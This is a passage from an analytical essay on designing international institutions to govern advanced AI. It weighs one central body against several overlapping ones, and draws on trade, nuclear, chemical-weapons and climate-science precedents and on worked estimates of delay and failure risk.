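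The 1947 talks produced a tariff agreement, not an organisation. The same governments were also planning an International Trade Organization with a much broader mandate, and finished its charter in Havana in March 1948. The US Congress never approved the charter, so the organisation never opened. The tariff agreement survived because its drafters had made it a separate text that governments could apply provisionally. This supports Cihon and colleagues' worry better than the eight-month figure does, since the narrow agreement took effect while the ambitious central body failed.

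Most of the delay in bringing the Kyoto Protocol into force came from its ratification rule. It required ratification by 55 parties, including industrialised countries that accounted for 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States pulled out in 2001, the emissions threshold could not be met without Russia, which ratified only in late 2004. The Paris climate agreement had a similar double threshold but took effect in under eleven months. States also had to commit to less under Paris, because each sets its own target.

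Founding delay therefore depends on the agenda, the ratification rule and how much the agreement demands. None of these cases compares one body with several. A group of small bodies will probably start work sooner than a single body. But if the plan needs all of them, as Belfield's plan for four linked institutions does, it is complete only when the slowest is ready. If each of four founding agreements has an independent 80 per cent chance of entering into force within three years, the chance that all four will do so is 41 per cent.

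According to Cihon and colleagues, a new technology is particularly hard to centralise when a few states have far more at stake than the rest, and when some states or private companies know much more than the others. Both conditions describe AI well, since most of the leading developers are in the United States or China and know more about their unreleased models than any government does.

A central body can also be brittle, failing to adapt when circumstances change. Cihon and colleagues cite the International Labour Organization, which struggled in the 1990s to reform how it makes rules and who takes part. The IAEA's decades of argument over the size of its Board are a similar case. Drafters can reduce this risk with clauses that make rules expire unless members renew them, or with fixed dates for renegotiation. Cihon and colleagues accept that such details matter more than centralisation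 itself. A central body may also be easier to lobby because lobbyists have only one place to go, although powerful actors can better afford to send people to several bodies.

### Strict rules or many members

Strict obligations (depth) usually make it harder for an agreement to attract a large membership (breadth). This trade-off is worst for a central body, which needs strict rules to be useful and nearly every important state as a member to be central. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that the American president could join without a Senate vote. The other parties accepted these weaker terms, but the United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025.

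Cihon and colleagues suggest that separate agreements can bring in states that would refuse a full package. They mention the US-led Asia-Pacific Partnership on Clean Development and Climate, which some scholars credit with getting commitments from states that the Kyoto Protocol did not bind. But those commitments were voluntary. The partnership therefore gained members much as the Paris Agreement did, by asking less of them, so it is weak evidence for having several bodies.

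The landmine ban is a better case. Campaigners were frustrated with the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN forum where states decide by consensus. Canada and other sympathetic governments negotiated a separate treaty, which 122 states signed in Ottawa in December 1997. It bans anti-personnel mines outright, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. The ban still mattered because many of the signatories had used or stored mines.

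An AI treaty would gain much less from 122 signatures if the countries with the leading developers were missing. But it would not need universal membership to cover most of the most advanced systems. A strict agreement between the United States, China and a handful of others might be enough, at least for a few years. Getting these two rivals into the same body is therefore a bigger difficulty than recruiting many members.

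Some researchers have proposed regulating military AI through several treaties, for instance on testing, legal responsibility and limits on use, so that powerful states could ratify some of them. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have threatened to leave the UN forum, as the landmine campaigners did. After thirteen years of discussion, governments there agreed on 21 November 2026 to begin developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. They have not decided whether the rules will be binding.

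### How patents moved from the UN to the trade talks

Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is likely to give the preferred answer. The history of patent rules shows how much the choice of body can change the result.

In the 1970s, states set most of their own patent law. The main treaty, from 1883, set no minimum patent term and did not specify which products states had to protect. India, for example, granted no patents on medicines themselves, so its companies could make cheap copies. In the UN Conference on Trade and Development (UNCTAD), where they had a majority, developing countries pressed for easier access to foreign technology. Cihon and colleagues recount that richer countries tried to move the subject to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that administers the patent and copyright treaties.

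WIPO did not give the richer countries what they wanted either. Developing countries asked for a revision of the 1883 treaty that would let them license patents more freely without the owner's consent. A conference to revise it opened in 1980, met several times and ended in 1984 without agreement. WIPO also could not in practice punish a state that ignored the existing rules.

American drug, software and entertainment companies then urged their government to treat weak patent and copyright protection as a trade problem. In September 1986 ministers put intellectual property on the agenda of the Uruguay Round. India and Brazil led the opposition, arguing that the subject belonged in WIPO. The United States also applied pressure outside the talks, putting tariffs on Brazilian goods in 1988 because Brazil did not protect drug patents. By April 1989 the opponents had agreed to negotiate on common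 standards.

The resulting agreement, TRIPS, took effect with the WTO in January 1995. It requires patents to last at least twenty years and to cover medicines, though poorer members got extra time to comply. States can enforce it through the WTO's dispute system. A government that disliked TRIPS could reject it only by staying out of the WTO, which would have meant losing access to other members' markets.

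Many of the same governments took part throughout, but their bargaining positions changed with the forum. The richer countries could be outvoted in UNCTAD, while at WIPO each side could block the other. In the trade talks, the richer countries controlled something the others badly wanted and could demand patent rules in return. Cihon and colleagues observe that the United States has led most of the successful moves from one forum to another.

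Weaker states can change forums as well. After 1995, developing countries and health campaigners raised the issue of AIDS drug prices in the World Health Organization and in human rights bodies. In 2001, WTO ministers declared that TRIPS should not prevent members from protecting public health. Meanwhile, the United States also changed forums, writing stricter patent rules into trade agreements with individual countries.

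A single AI organisation would not stop governments from moving an issue to another body. WIPO was already the specialised body for patents, and governments that disliked its decisions went to an organisation with a different subject. They could likewise move AI issues into trade, export control or military alliances. President Macron's plan to make market access depend on the principles of the Paris Call would already tie AI safety to trade. A founding agreement can say that its own dispute procedure comes first, but this binds only the members, and only as long as they think it is worth complying.

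Forum shopping can also rescue a negotiation. Panke and Friedrichs (2023), in *Regime Complexity as an Asset?*, studied the Arms Trade Treaty and concluded that overlapping institutions helped negotiators get past gridlock and reach a stronger text than the least willing states would have accepted. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the treaty at a conference that required consensus. Its supporters then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3.

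### Coordination without a central body

Separate organisations sometimes coordinate well without anyone in charge. The parties to the UN climate convention have often prompted other organisations to cut emissions in their own fields. GATT and many smaller trade agreements eventually came together in the WTO. Supporters of decentralised governance add that several bodies can try different methods and learn from each other's mistakes.

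These cases show that coordination can grow from below, but only slowly, and even five years would be too slow for AI. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to limit emissions from ships and aircraft through the UN's shipping and aviation agencies. The shipping agency adopted its first binding efficiency rules in 2011, and the aviation agency agreed on a scheme to offset emissions in 2016. The WTO opened 47 years after GATT took effect.

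Cihon and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring whether the existing bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative. They suggest surveying officials and comparing documents automatically. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a journal article that applies the same trade-offs to AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, also recommends monitoring. Monitoring is useful as long as somebody decides in advance what finding would justify a merger or a new body. Otherwise it could continue for years without leading to any action.

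### Whether several bodies are safer than one

A central body handles many issues, so its failure does more damage. Cihon and colleagues argue that a decentralised system would fail as badly only if all its institutions broke down, or failed to adapt, at the same time.

Suppose each of four bodies has a 10 per cent chance of failing in a given decade, independently of the others. The chance that all four fail is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent. If there were only one body, the chance of being left with no working body would be 10 per cent, a thousand times higher.

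But international bodies tend to depend on the same few governments. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the most powerful members quarrel and withdraw from all four bodies, causing them all to fail. To keep each body's total risk at 10 per cent, its chance of failing when there is no quarrel must be about 5.3 per cent, because 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053 is roughly 0.10. The chance that all four fail is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053⁴, which is almost exactly 5 per cent. That is five hundred times higher than if the bodies failed independently, although each body's own risk is the same. Adding more bodies would hardly help, since the quarrel would make those fail too.

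The claim also assumes that a surviving body can take over the work of the others. If each of the four does a necessary job that the rest cannot do, the arrangement breaks down when any one fails.

| Arrangement | What counts as failure | Independent failures | With a shared quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One body | It fails | 10% | 10% |
| Four bodies that can replace each other | All four fail | 0.01% | 5% |
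| Four bodies with separate necessary jobs | At least one fails | 34% | 23% |

The percentages are invented, but a single cause can harm several institutions at once. On 20 January 2025 the United States ordered its withdrawal from both the World Health Organization and the Paris Agreement. The two have almost no subject matter or staff in common, but they shared a powerful member whose policy had changed. Both survived, though the WHO lost its largest funder.

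Bodies can also share weaknesses in their design. *Institutional Overlap in Global Governance and the Design of Intergovernmental Organizations* (Reinsberg and Westerwinter, 2023) compared 534 organisations and found that new ones tend to resemble the existing organisations they overlap with, particularly those that have survived. Copying saves negotiators time and some guesswork, but it may also repeat a flaw in the original, such as an amendment rule that nobody can satisfy, across several bodies.

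The network of AI safety institutes and WAICO have few if any members in common, so one government's withdrawal is unlikely to ruin both. For the same reason, WAICO could hardly take over the testing of American models if the network collapsed. Bodies with the same members can replace each other more easily, but the same political disputes can disrupt them all. A designer who wants a reliable backup needs several sources of money and at least two bodies with access to the same developers.

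### Measuring overlap

Most writing on overlapping institutions describes a single field, which makes it hard to tell whether overlap generally helps or hurts. A few researchers have tried to measure overlap. *How Organizational Overlap Shapes Delegation*, by Lenz, Eran and colleagues, uses a score that two of them developed earlier. The score multiplies the share of members that two organisations have in common by the share of policy areas they have in common.

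If a safety organisation with 40 members and four policy areas shares 10 members and two areas with a standards organisation that has 20 members and five areas, together they have 50 different members and seven different areas. Their overlap score is the shared fraction of members times the shared fraction of areas, 10/50 × 2/7, or about 0.06. The score is zero if two organisations share no members or no policy areas, since such bodies rarely interfere with each other. A second version uses fractions of one organisation's own members and areas. The standards organisation shares half of its members and two of its five areas with the safety organisation, so its score towards that organisation is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Averaging its scores towards all the other organisations gives its overall overlap.

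Across 76 of the world's more authoritative organisations, the average overlap score for a pair doubled between 1970 and 2014, from about 0.01 to 0.02, mostly because organisations took on new policy areas. Reinsberg and Westerwinter found a steady decline in overlap from 1945 to 2014, but they compared new organisations with existing ones, used a larger sample, and also counted the kind of work each body does. The two findings can both be true if founders look for areas that existing organisations don't cover and the new organisations expand afterwards. If so, a clear division of mandates between AI bodies at the start may not last.

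### Overlap and weak organisations in Africa

Lenz and colleagues applied the score to 24 African regional economic organisations between 1970 and 2020. Africa has perhaps more of these than any other continent, and the number in operation rose from nine to nineteen over the period. The researchers also scored each organisation's delegation from 0 to 1 and tested whether organisations with more overlap had less delegation, controlling for trade, wealth, armed conflict, the number of members and policy areas, and fixed differences between organisations.

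In the main model, moving from no overlap to the highest level in the sample (0.21) is associated with a drop of about 0.05 in delegation, on a scale where the strongest organisation reached 0.62. This is a small effect for one year. But the model also uses each year's delegation to predict the next year's, so a lasting increase in overlap would have a growing effect, eventually lowering delegation by up to about 0.4 if we take the coefficients at face value. That larger figure depends heavily on the model being right.

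Two West African organisations illustrate the pattern. The Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) has relatively little overlap, around 0.06, and its delegation score rose from 0.09 in the late 1970s to 0.62 in the late 2010s. The Mano River Union, whose members all belong to ECOWAS, has an overlap of about 0.16, and its delegation score stayed at 0.06 for almost five decades.

Lenz and colleagues suggest two reasons. Governments that meet in several organisations learn about each other there, so they have less need for a strong secretariat to keep them informed. They can also take issues to another organisation, which makes them less committed to any one of them. When two organisations overlap a lot, the gap in delegation between them tends to widen, perhaps because members invest in the stronger body and neglect the other.

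Causation could partly run the other way, since governments may set up a new organisation because the old one is weak. The researchers used overlap from the previous year, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it. Average delegation in the sample also doubled between 1995 and 2005, from about 0.12 to 0.24, while overlap was generally rising. Overlap evidently did not stop African governments from building stronger organisations, though it may have affected which ones they chose to build. If AI bodies follow this pattern, one or two of several bodies with similar mandates would probably become influential, while others would mostly hold meetings.

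### When competition raises standards

More bodies can lead states to adopt stricter or laxer policies, and *Race to the Bottom?* (Pratt, 2018) models when each happens. In the model, each state has a preferred level of strictness between 0 and 1. An institution sets a minimum standard and rewards states that meet it. A state tightens its policy only if the reward outweighs the drawbacks of the change.

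Suppose countries' rules for AI developers are spread evenly along this scale. One body certifies every country at 0.6 or above, and a certificate is worth the cost of moving 0.2 along the scale. Countries between 0.4 and 0.6, a fifth of the total, tighten their rules to get it. Then a second body offers an equally valuable certificate to every country at 0.1 or above. Those countries already qualify for the second certificate, so they no longer tighten their rules. Only countries below 0.1, a tenth of the total, now do so.

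The result is different if the second body is stricter and its certificate is worth more. Suppose it demands 0.9 and offers a reward of 0.45. Countries between 0.4 and 0.6 still tighten their rules to satisfy the first body, and those between 0.65 and 0.9 now tighten theirs to satisfy the second. In total, 45 per cent of countries become stricter. Extra bodies can therefore raise standards, provided outsiders can tell the certificates apart and value the stricter one more.

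Pratt compared two fields that roughly match these cases, development lending and election monitoring. A development loan is worth the same whichever bank provides it, but approval from a strict election monitor is better evidence that an election was fair than approval from a lenient one. The study matched states that gained access to an additional institution with similar states that did not, and followed both groups over time.

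A new election monitor was associated with a rise of about 0.25 points in election quality, on a scale from 1 to 8, in a matched sample of 1,901 yearly observations of states. A new development bank had no detectable effect on economic regulation in a sample of 796. The standardised effects were 0.07 for election monitors and 0.01 for banks, so even the election effect is small. The model predicted that a new bank would have either no effect or a harmful one, and the lack of a detectable effect does not show that competition between banks made policy worse. Elections also differ from loans in many ways besides the value of a certificate.

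For AI, the effect of having several certifiers depends largely on what a certificate is for. If it only gives the right to buy chips, governments will look for the most lenient certifier. If hospitals, insurers and other governments consider who issued it, a strict certifier could attract countries that want to show they are careful. Those relying on the certificate would need to understand how certifiers differ, which is hard when the tests are technical and change every few months.

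### Why some overlaps turn into conflicts

The motives behind an overlap also affect how it turns out. Kreuder-Sonnen, Schmotz and Zürn (2025), in *The complex effects of regime complexity*, grouped 77 conflicts between the rules of different international institutions and followed selected cases in detail. Some conflicts arise as side effects when two institutions respond to a new event in incompatible ways. Those involved don't necessarily want to harm the other institution, so they are likely to cooperate on a solution, which can leave the institutions better connected. Conflicts in which a government or another actor deliberately uses one set of rules against another are more likely to split the system.

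The study, published in the *European Journal of International Relations*, looked only at cases that had become open conflicts, so it cannot show how often overlap causes no trouble. An earlier collection of research on the subject was fairly optimistic. In its introduction, *After Fragmentation*, Zürn and Kreuder-Sonnen judged that conflicts led to cooperative management more often than not.

Energy policy provides an example of deliberate overlap. According to Faude and Fuß, a group of states founded the International Renewable Energy Agency in 2009 because they disliked the older International Energy Agency's focus on fossil fuels. They wanted to get around opposition within the older agency and promote different norms, and conflict followed.

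If WAICO's technical standards happen to differ from those the safety institutes use, engineers from both sides could probably reconcile them. The conflict will be much harder to settle if a government cites WAICO's standards as a reason to refuse an inspection under another agreement. Drafters cannot control members' motives, but they can require members to say which rules they are following before a dispute begins.

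### When to choose one body and when to choose several

A single body is better when states could get the same benefit by satisfying any one of several bodies. Checking compliance with a limit on training is the clearest case in AI. If two inspectorates could each clear a country to buy advanced chips, the more lenient one would attract the countries that most needed inspecting. A single body also makes sense when small states must be able to take part, or when the work requires scarce experts and confidential access to developers. But it needs the support of the states where the leading developers are, and it would not be central in practice if the United States or China refused to join.

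Several bodies are preferable when nobody yet knows the right method. Tests for dangerous capabilities are still changing, and two institutes that examine the same model separately may catch each other's mistakes. Separate bodies also make sense when rival powers would accept a narrow agreement but refuse a broad one, or when the jobs are so different that combining them would achieve little. Sharing medical AI with poorer countries, for instance, has little to do with inspecting data centres.

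An organisation can also start with one essential job and add others through separate protocols, each with its own members and expiry date. Its founders then don't have to settle everything at the start, and one protocol can fail without bringing down the rest. A quarrel among governments could still affect the whole arrangement, because the same governments would fund the core organisation. Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, since it might survive for decades and block a better replacement. Drafters who are unsure about the design should therefore give the central body a small mandate that expires unless its members renew it.

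## Dividing mandates and passing decisions between bodies

Once drafters know roughly how many bodies they want, they have to decide which tasks each body will do. International bodies for advanced AI could have five tasks: assessing the science, setting rules, verifying that states and companies comply, punishing violations, and spreading the benefits of the technology. One organisation can do all five, five organisations can do one each, or the organs of one organisation can share them, as the IAEA's inspectors, Board and General Conference do.

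When two bodies divide tasks between them, one has to pass cases to the other. If one body finds a violation and another decides the penalty, the second can delay, reopen the facts or refuse to act. Giving both tasks to one body avoids the handover, but people who do one task may then have a reason to do the other badly.

### The case for and against each pair

| Tasks | Reason to combine them | Reason to separate them |
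|---|---|---|
| Science and rules | Rule-makers get evidence on the questions they have to settle | Governments fight over a finding because a rule may follow from it |
| Science and verification | Inspectors see unreleased systems that outside scientists cannot | Inspectors must keep secrets, while scientists need to publish |
| Science and punishment | Penalties rest on expert evidence | An accused state has a reason to discredit the scientists |
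| Science and benefits | Experts can match the technology to each country's needs | Staff may play down the risks of what they hand out |
| Rules and verification | Inspectors can warn that nobody will be able to check a rule | Staff who helped to write a rule may be slow to report that it has failed |
| Rules and punishment | The members who wrote a rule know what they meant by it | A majority can write a rule with one rival in mind and then punish that rival |
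| Rules and benefits | Access to technology rewards states for accepting strict rules | Members eager for the technology may bargain the rules down |
| Verification and punishment | A finding can lead quickly to a penalty | States show inspectors less when any finding may cost them |
| Verification and benefits | States accept inspectors in return for help | The body needs the goodwill of the states it inspects |
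| Punishment and benefits | The body can withhold help from violators | Patients and students lose out for something their government did |

Setting rules and verifying compliance are probably the easiest two jobs to combine in one body. A limit on training runs is of little use if inspectors cannot measure the runs, and the inspectors are likely to notice this problem first. The governance organisation that Ho and colleagues proposed might do both jobs.

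Verification and punishment are harder to combine in one body. Verification needs technical staff that states will trust with secrets. Punishment is a political decision that states have to carry out, because they control trade, banks and borders. The nuclear and chemical weapons agreements therefore leave the heaviest penalties to the UN Security Council.

### The IAEA's double task

The longest argument over dividing mandates has been about verification and benefits, because the IAEA does both. World Nuclear News' *IAEA's presence is expanding, says Grossi* describes its dual mission as "to promote and control the atom". According to a presentation from the Carnegie Endowment (2017), US President Dwight Eisenhower had proposed such an agency when hopes for nuclear energy were high, and eighty-one countries approved its charter. Most of them had neither reactors nor bombs, so inspections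 alone would have offered them little. The training and medical isotopes that the agency also supplied gave them a reason to accept inspections.

The Agency can also withdraw its help. In March 2007, after the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA's Board suspended 22 of the 55 technical projects involving Iran.

Critics think the two tasks undermine each other. CounterPunch's *The IAEA Cannot Both Police Proliferation and Promote Nuclear Power* (2024), which opposes nuclear power, attacks the Agency for co-hosting a summit in Brussels to promote it. The article argues that civilian nuclear energy inherently works against stopping the spread of weapons.

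Part of this objection would remain even if a separate agency did the promoting, because the equipment that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. A split could, however, remove the Agency's temptation to be lenient with states it assists. The record on Iran shows little sign of that temptation, since inspectors documented Iran's breaches in the same years that the Agency was helping it with civilian projects. But that case drew worldwide attention, and leniency towards a less prominent state would be much harder to detect.

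The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. Critics had complained that officials who wanted more reactors were also judging whether reactors were safe. An AI body that both distributed models and tested them would be in a similar position. If its testers found that a model it had already supplied to eighty countries could help someone make a weapon, the body would have to publicise its own mistake.

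Drafters who want to offer help in exchange for inspections can still keep both tasks in one organisation. They can give the inspectors a separate budget and let them report directly to the council. The IAEA separates the two tasks only partly, because its inspectors and assistance staff work in different departments under the same Director General.

### How governments approve the IPCC's summaries

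The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, assesses climate science but does not make rules, which governments negotiate separately under the UN climate convention. But the same governments must approve the Summary for Policymakers for each major report line by line. According to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas*, an assessment involves 782 authors, 66,000 scientific articles and almost 200,000 review comments, so the summary is the only part that most ministers could realistically read.

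De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* draws on years of observing the sessions to describe the procedure, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) sets out the stages of review.

1. Governments decide to produce a report, set its timetable and approve an outline with chapter titles and bullet points.
2. Scientists write the report. Experts review it first, then experts and governments together, then governments alone.
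3. Delegates meet for about a week, or two if they meet online, and go through the summary sentence by sentence. The authors sit on a podium and judge whether each proposed change fits the underlying research.
4. If a few delegations still object to a sentence, they step aside with the authors for an informal "huddle". If many object, the chair sends the sentence to a contact group, which one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country lead together. It can meet for days.
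5. The session accepts a sentence when nobody asks to speak. If agreement is impossible, governments can record their disagreement in a footnote or the minutes, or agree to delete the sentence.

Governments do not edit the much longer scientific report in this way. The authors can also resist changes to the summary, since the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments altered a statement without the authors' consent. In 2014, governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, and the two sides agreed the next day.

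The long approval procedure wins acceptance for the IPCC's summaries, because a government that has spent a week on the wording will find it awkward to dispute them at the next climate negotiation. De Pryck also finds that most government comments make the text clearer, and that some bring abstract statements closer to political reality. In recent assessments the summaries grew by 17 to 53 per cent during government review and approval, though they shrank in some of the most politically sensitive cases.

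A government that approves a report's summary in one body may not support the report in another. In 2018, after approving the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States had the minutes record that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. Later that year, at the UN climate talks, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

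### What approval costs in content and time

Governments have fought hardest over statements that might affect what they would have to do. In 2014 several objected to a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and to a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, both of which were relevant to the negotiations for the Paris Agreement. Some authors complained that the result was a summary by policymakers rather than for them. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China, the United States and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that significantly altered the summary of that year's final report.

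Findings that some governments oppose can still be approved. The 2013 summary included the idea of a carbon budget, a limit on the total carbon dioxide that people can emit for a given amount of warming. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions, and the budget was reportedly the last part that delegates approved. *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea reached the summary, found that the report's authors had expected resistance and prepared their chapter for it.

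The approval session can be exhausting. In March 2023 delegates worked until 2 a.m. on the Thursday and finished on the Sunday, two days late, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2023). But a session of a week or two is a small part of a cycle that lasts five years or more. Governments can cause much longer delays at the start of the cycle. In early 2025 they put off agreeing on the next assessment's timetable for the third time, according to Climate Analytics (2025), a research institute. This made it more likely that two of the three main reports would come too late for the UN's next review of global climate action.

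Governments can also keep a subject out of a report before anyone has written about it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* lists terms that governments removed or weakened in the outlines for the next reports. They removed "maladaptation", meaning adaptation that leaves people worse off, and the outlines largely avoided fossil fuels. Authors can still discuss a subject outside the outline, but without a clear mandate. Anyone designing a similar panel should therefore look as closely at who approves the outline and timetable as at who approves the summary.

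*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the International AI Safety Report as the work of 96 experts, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. The report's main purpose is to bring the evidence together, and Bommasani thinks that should remain its main purpose. He wants NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, to develop a consensus among scientists about AI policy. That would avoid diplomatic negotiations, but the consensus would not commit any government to anything. Many of the researchers also work for AI companies, a conflict of interest that Bommasani believes the conference could manage.

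An AI panel could combine some benefits of both methods. Its experts would publish their full report on a fixed date, whatever governments thought of it. Governments would then have a few days to approve a statement of one or two pages, with any objections in footnotes. They would feel less ownership than they do of an IPCC summary, but they could not hold back the evidence while new models came out.

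### Delay in series

A finding has little effect until other bodies act on it, and each meets on its own schedule. Suppose a scientific panel has to confirm a new risk, a technical council has to write a rule, and an assembly has to adopt it, with each body meeting every six months. A case that reaches a body at a random time waits up to six months for the next meeting, or three on average. A case that goes through all three bodies waits nine months on average, not counting deliberation, and about one in six waits more than a year.

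If a decision must pass through n bodies one after another, and each meets every T months, the average added wait is n × T/2 months. If all the bodies consider it in parallel and each must approve it, the wait lasts until the last of them meets, which takes n × T/(n + 1) months on average. For three bodies that meet every six months, that is four and a half months.

| Arrangement of the three bodies | Average wait for meetings |
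|---|---|
| One after another, with unrelated calendars | 9 months |
| The same, but each body needs the papers a month in advance | 12 months |
| One after another, all meeting in the same week | 15 months |
| One after another, with meetings a month apart in the right order | 5 months |
| All three take up the file at once | 4.5 months |
| The panel meets every six months; the other two can meet at a week's notice | About 3.5 months |
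| All three can meet at a week's notice | 3 weeks |

Holding all the meetings in one week saves delegates a good deal of travel, but unless the bodies can pass a file along during that week, it will miss the next body's meeting and wait another six months. Drafters can avoid this delay without any drawback by scheduling the meetings in the order in which the bodies handle a file and leaving a short gap between them.

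When bodies work in parallel, an assembly might spend weeks preparing a penalty for a violation that the inspectors then fail to confirm, and the accused state would say that everyone had already made up their minds. The bodies can reduce both problems by preparing at the same time but voting one after the other. Standing sessions are faster still, but they require each member to keep a representative available all year.

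These figures assume that every body decides at its first opportunity. If each were as likely to postpone a file as to decide it at any given meeting, every body would need one extra meeting on average. This would add 18 months and bring the total to 27 months, so postponement can cause much more delay than the meeting calendar.

### Iran's nuclear file, 2005–2006

The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the second time in September 2026. The first time was in 2006, and the dates below cover that case from the Board's finding to the first sanctions.

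| Date | Body | Step | Vote | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | IAEA Board | Finds that Iran has not complied with its inspection agreement | 22–1, 12 abstentions | – |
| 4 February 2006 | IAEA Board | Asks the Director General to report the case to the Security Council | 27–3, 5 abstentions | 133 |
| 29 March 2006 | Security Council | Issues a statement by its president, which is not binding | None | 53 |
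| 31 July 2006 | Security Council | Demands in Resolution 1696 that Iran suspend uranium enrichment by 31 August | 14–1 | 124 |
| 23 December 2006 | Security Council | Imposes the first sanctions, in Resolution 1737 | 15–0 | 145 |

The whole process took 455 days (about 15 months). Before that, the Board had taken more than 22 months to reach a formal finding after the Director General reported many of the breaches on 10 November 2003.

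Meeting dates explain little of the delay, since the Board could call special meetings, as it did for the February vote. The Statute required the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council but set no deadline, and members used that freedom to wait. In its September resolution, reproduced in Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), the Board put off deciding "the timing and content of the report". Iran Watch's *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) shows the American delegate telling the Board in February that members had held back in September and November to give Iran another chance to choose diplomacy.

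A quicker referral might well have ended in a veto. Russia and China, which could each veto any Council resolution, had abstained in September, according to the Arms Control Association's account of the February vote. On 30 January they agreed with the United States, Britain, France and Germany to support a report to the Council, as long as the Council waited until after the Board's March meeting before deciding to act. Both then voted for the report. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) reports that only Qatar opposed the Council's demand in July. In December the Council voted unanimously for sanctions.

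Iran also used the time to work on enrichment. In January 2006 it removed the seals that inspectors had placed on its enrichment equipment, and by 15 February it was feeding uranium gas into ten linked centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Ten centrifuges could not produce enough material for a bomb, but running them gave Iran's engineers experience that later resolutions could not undo.

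The referral led Iran to restrict the inspectors' access. Iran had been allowing wider inspections voluntarily, and it stopped the day after the Board's vote. At Iran's request, the Agency also removed cameras and seals that the basic inspection agreement did not require. Placing the inspectors and the body that could punish Iran in separate organisations, in different cities, did not protect the inspections, because Iran knew that the inspectors' findings would go to the Council. An AI agreement should therefore legally require states from the start to give inspectors the access they need, since a state can withdraw voluntary access as soon as a case turns against it.

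The Council also sent work back to the IAEA. The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006) records that the sanctions resolution asked the agency's Director General to report within 60 days on whether Iran had stopped enrichment. This deadline was tighter than any the Statute had imposed on the Board. A founding agreement could put a similar limit on the first handover by requiring the secretariat to send a finding on after, say, thirty days unless the council votes to stop it. Members could still delay the finding, but only openly and with enough votes.

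### Who could name the attackers in Syria

In the Syrian case, a veto ended an investigation into who had used chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning those weapons, had a fact-finding mission in Syria, but the mission could say only whether chemical weapons had been used, not who had used them. The Security Council created the joint UN–OPCW investigation in August 2015 to identify those responsible.

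The joint investigation needed the Security Council's approval to continue because the Council had set it up for a limited time. In October 2017 the investigators concluded that Syria was responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension in November, according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament. The OPCW's fact-finding mission continued but still had no mandate to name the attackers. The UN Human Rights Council's commission of inquiry on Syria could name them, but it worked outside the chemical weapons treaty.

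Members of the OPCW moved the task of identifying those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria to a body without a veto. On 29 May 2018 Britain and eleven other countries asked for a special session of all members, and more than 64 countries supported the request (Sanders-Zakre, 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*). On 27 June the members adopted the British-led proposal by 82 votes to 24, which met the required two-thirds majority. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, counts 26 abstentions and five defeated amendments. The decision created a team inside the OPCW to do the work.

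Syria's ambassador objected that the decision was political and had no basis in the treaty (Al-Sabbagh (2018), in *Explanation of Vote*). The legal objection is arguable. The treaty does not expressly give the OPCW the task of assigning blame for attacks, which is closer to a prosecutor's job than to the work of the technical organisation that states had joined. But the treaty bans the use of chemical weapons and requires members to promote compliance, which is hard to do without knowing who broke the ban. Drafters can avoid this dispute by specifying in the founding agreement who may attribute a violation.

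The new team published its first report in April 2020, almost 29 months after the joint investigation closed. Getting a new mandate took about seven of those months, and recruiting the team and investigating took the rest. The report found the Syrian Air Force responsible for three attacks in March 2017. In April 2021 the team also blamed the air force for a chlorine attack. Later that month the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to censure Syria and suspend some of its rights in the organisation (Arms Control Today, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

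Losing voting rights is a mild penalty for using chemical weapons. Binding sanctions still required a Security Council vote, which Russia could veto. But the team put an official finding on record, which governments and prosecutors could use without waiting for the Council. If an AI agreement leaves punishment to a body where the leading AI powers have vetoes, it should at least keep fact-finding and attribution outside that body. It should also give the investigators a permanent mandate, so that no single state can end their work by blocking its renewal.

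### Who leads and who does what

Political scientists Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt compare groups of overlapping institutions on two dimensions. The first is authority relations, meaning how far some institutions accept another's right to set definitive rules or direct common work. An organisation can have strong powers over its members and still have no authority over the other institutions in its group. The second is differentiation, meaning how far the institutions do different jobs or cover different regions.

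| | Institutions do different jobs | Institutions do similar jobs |
|---|---|---|
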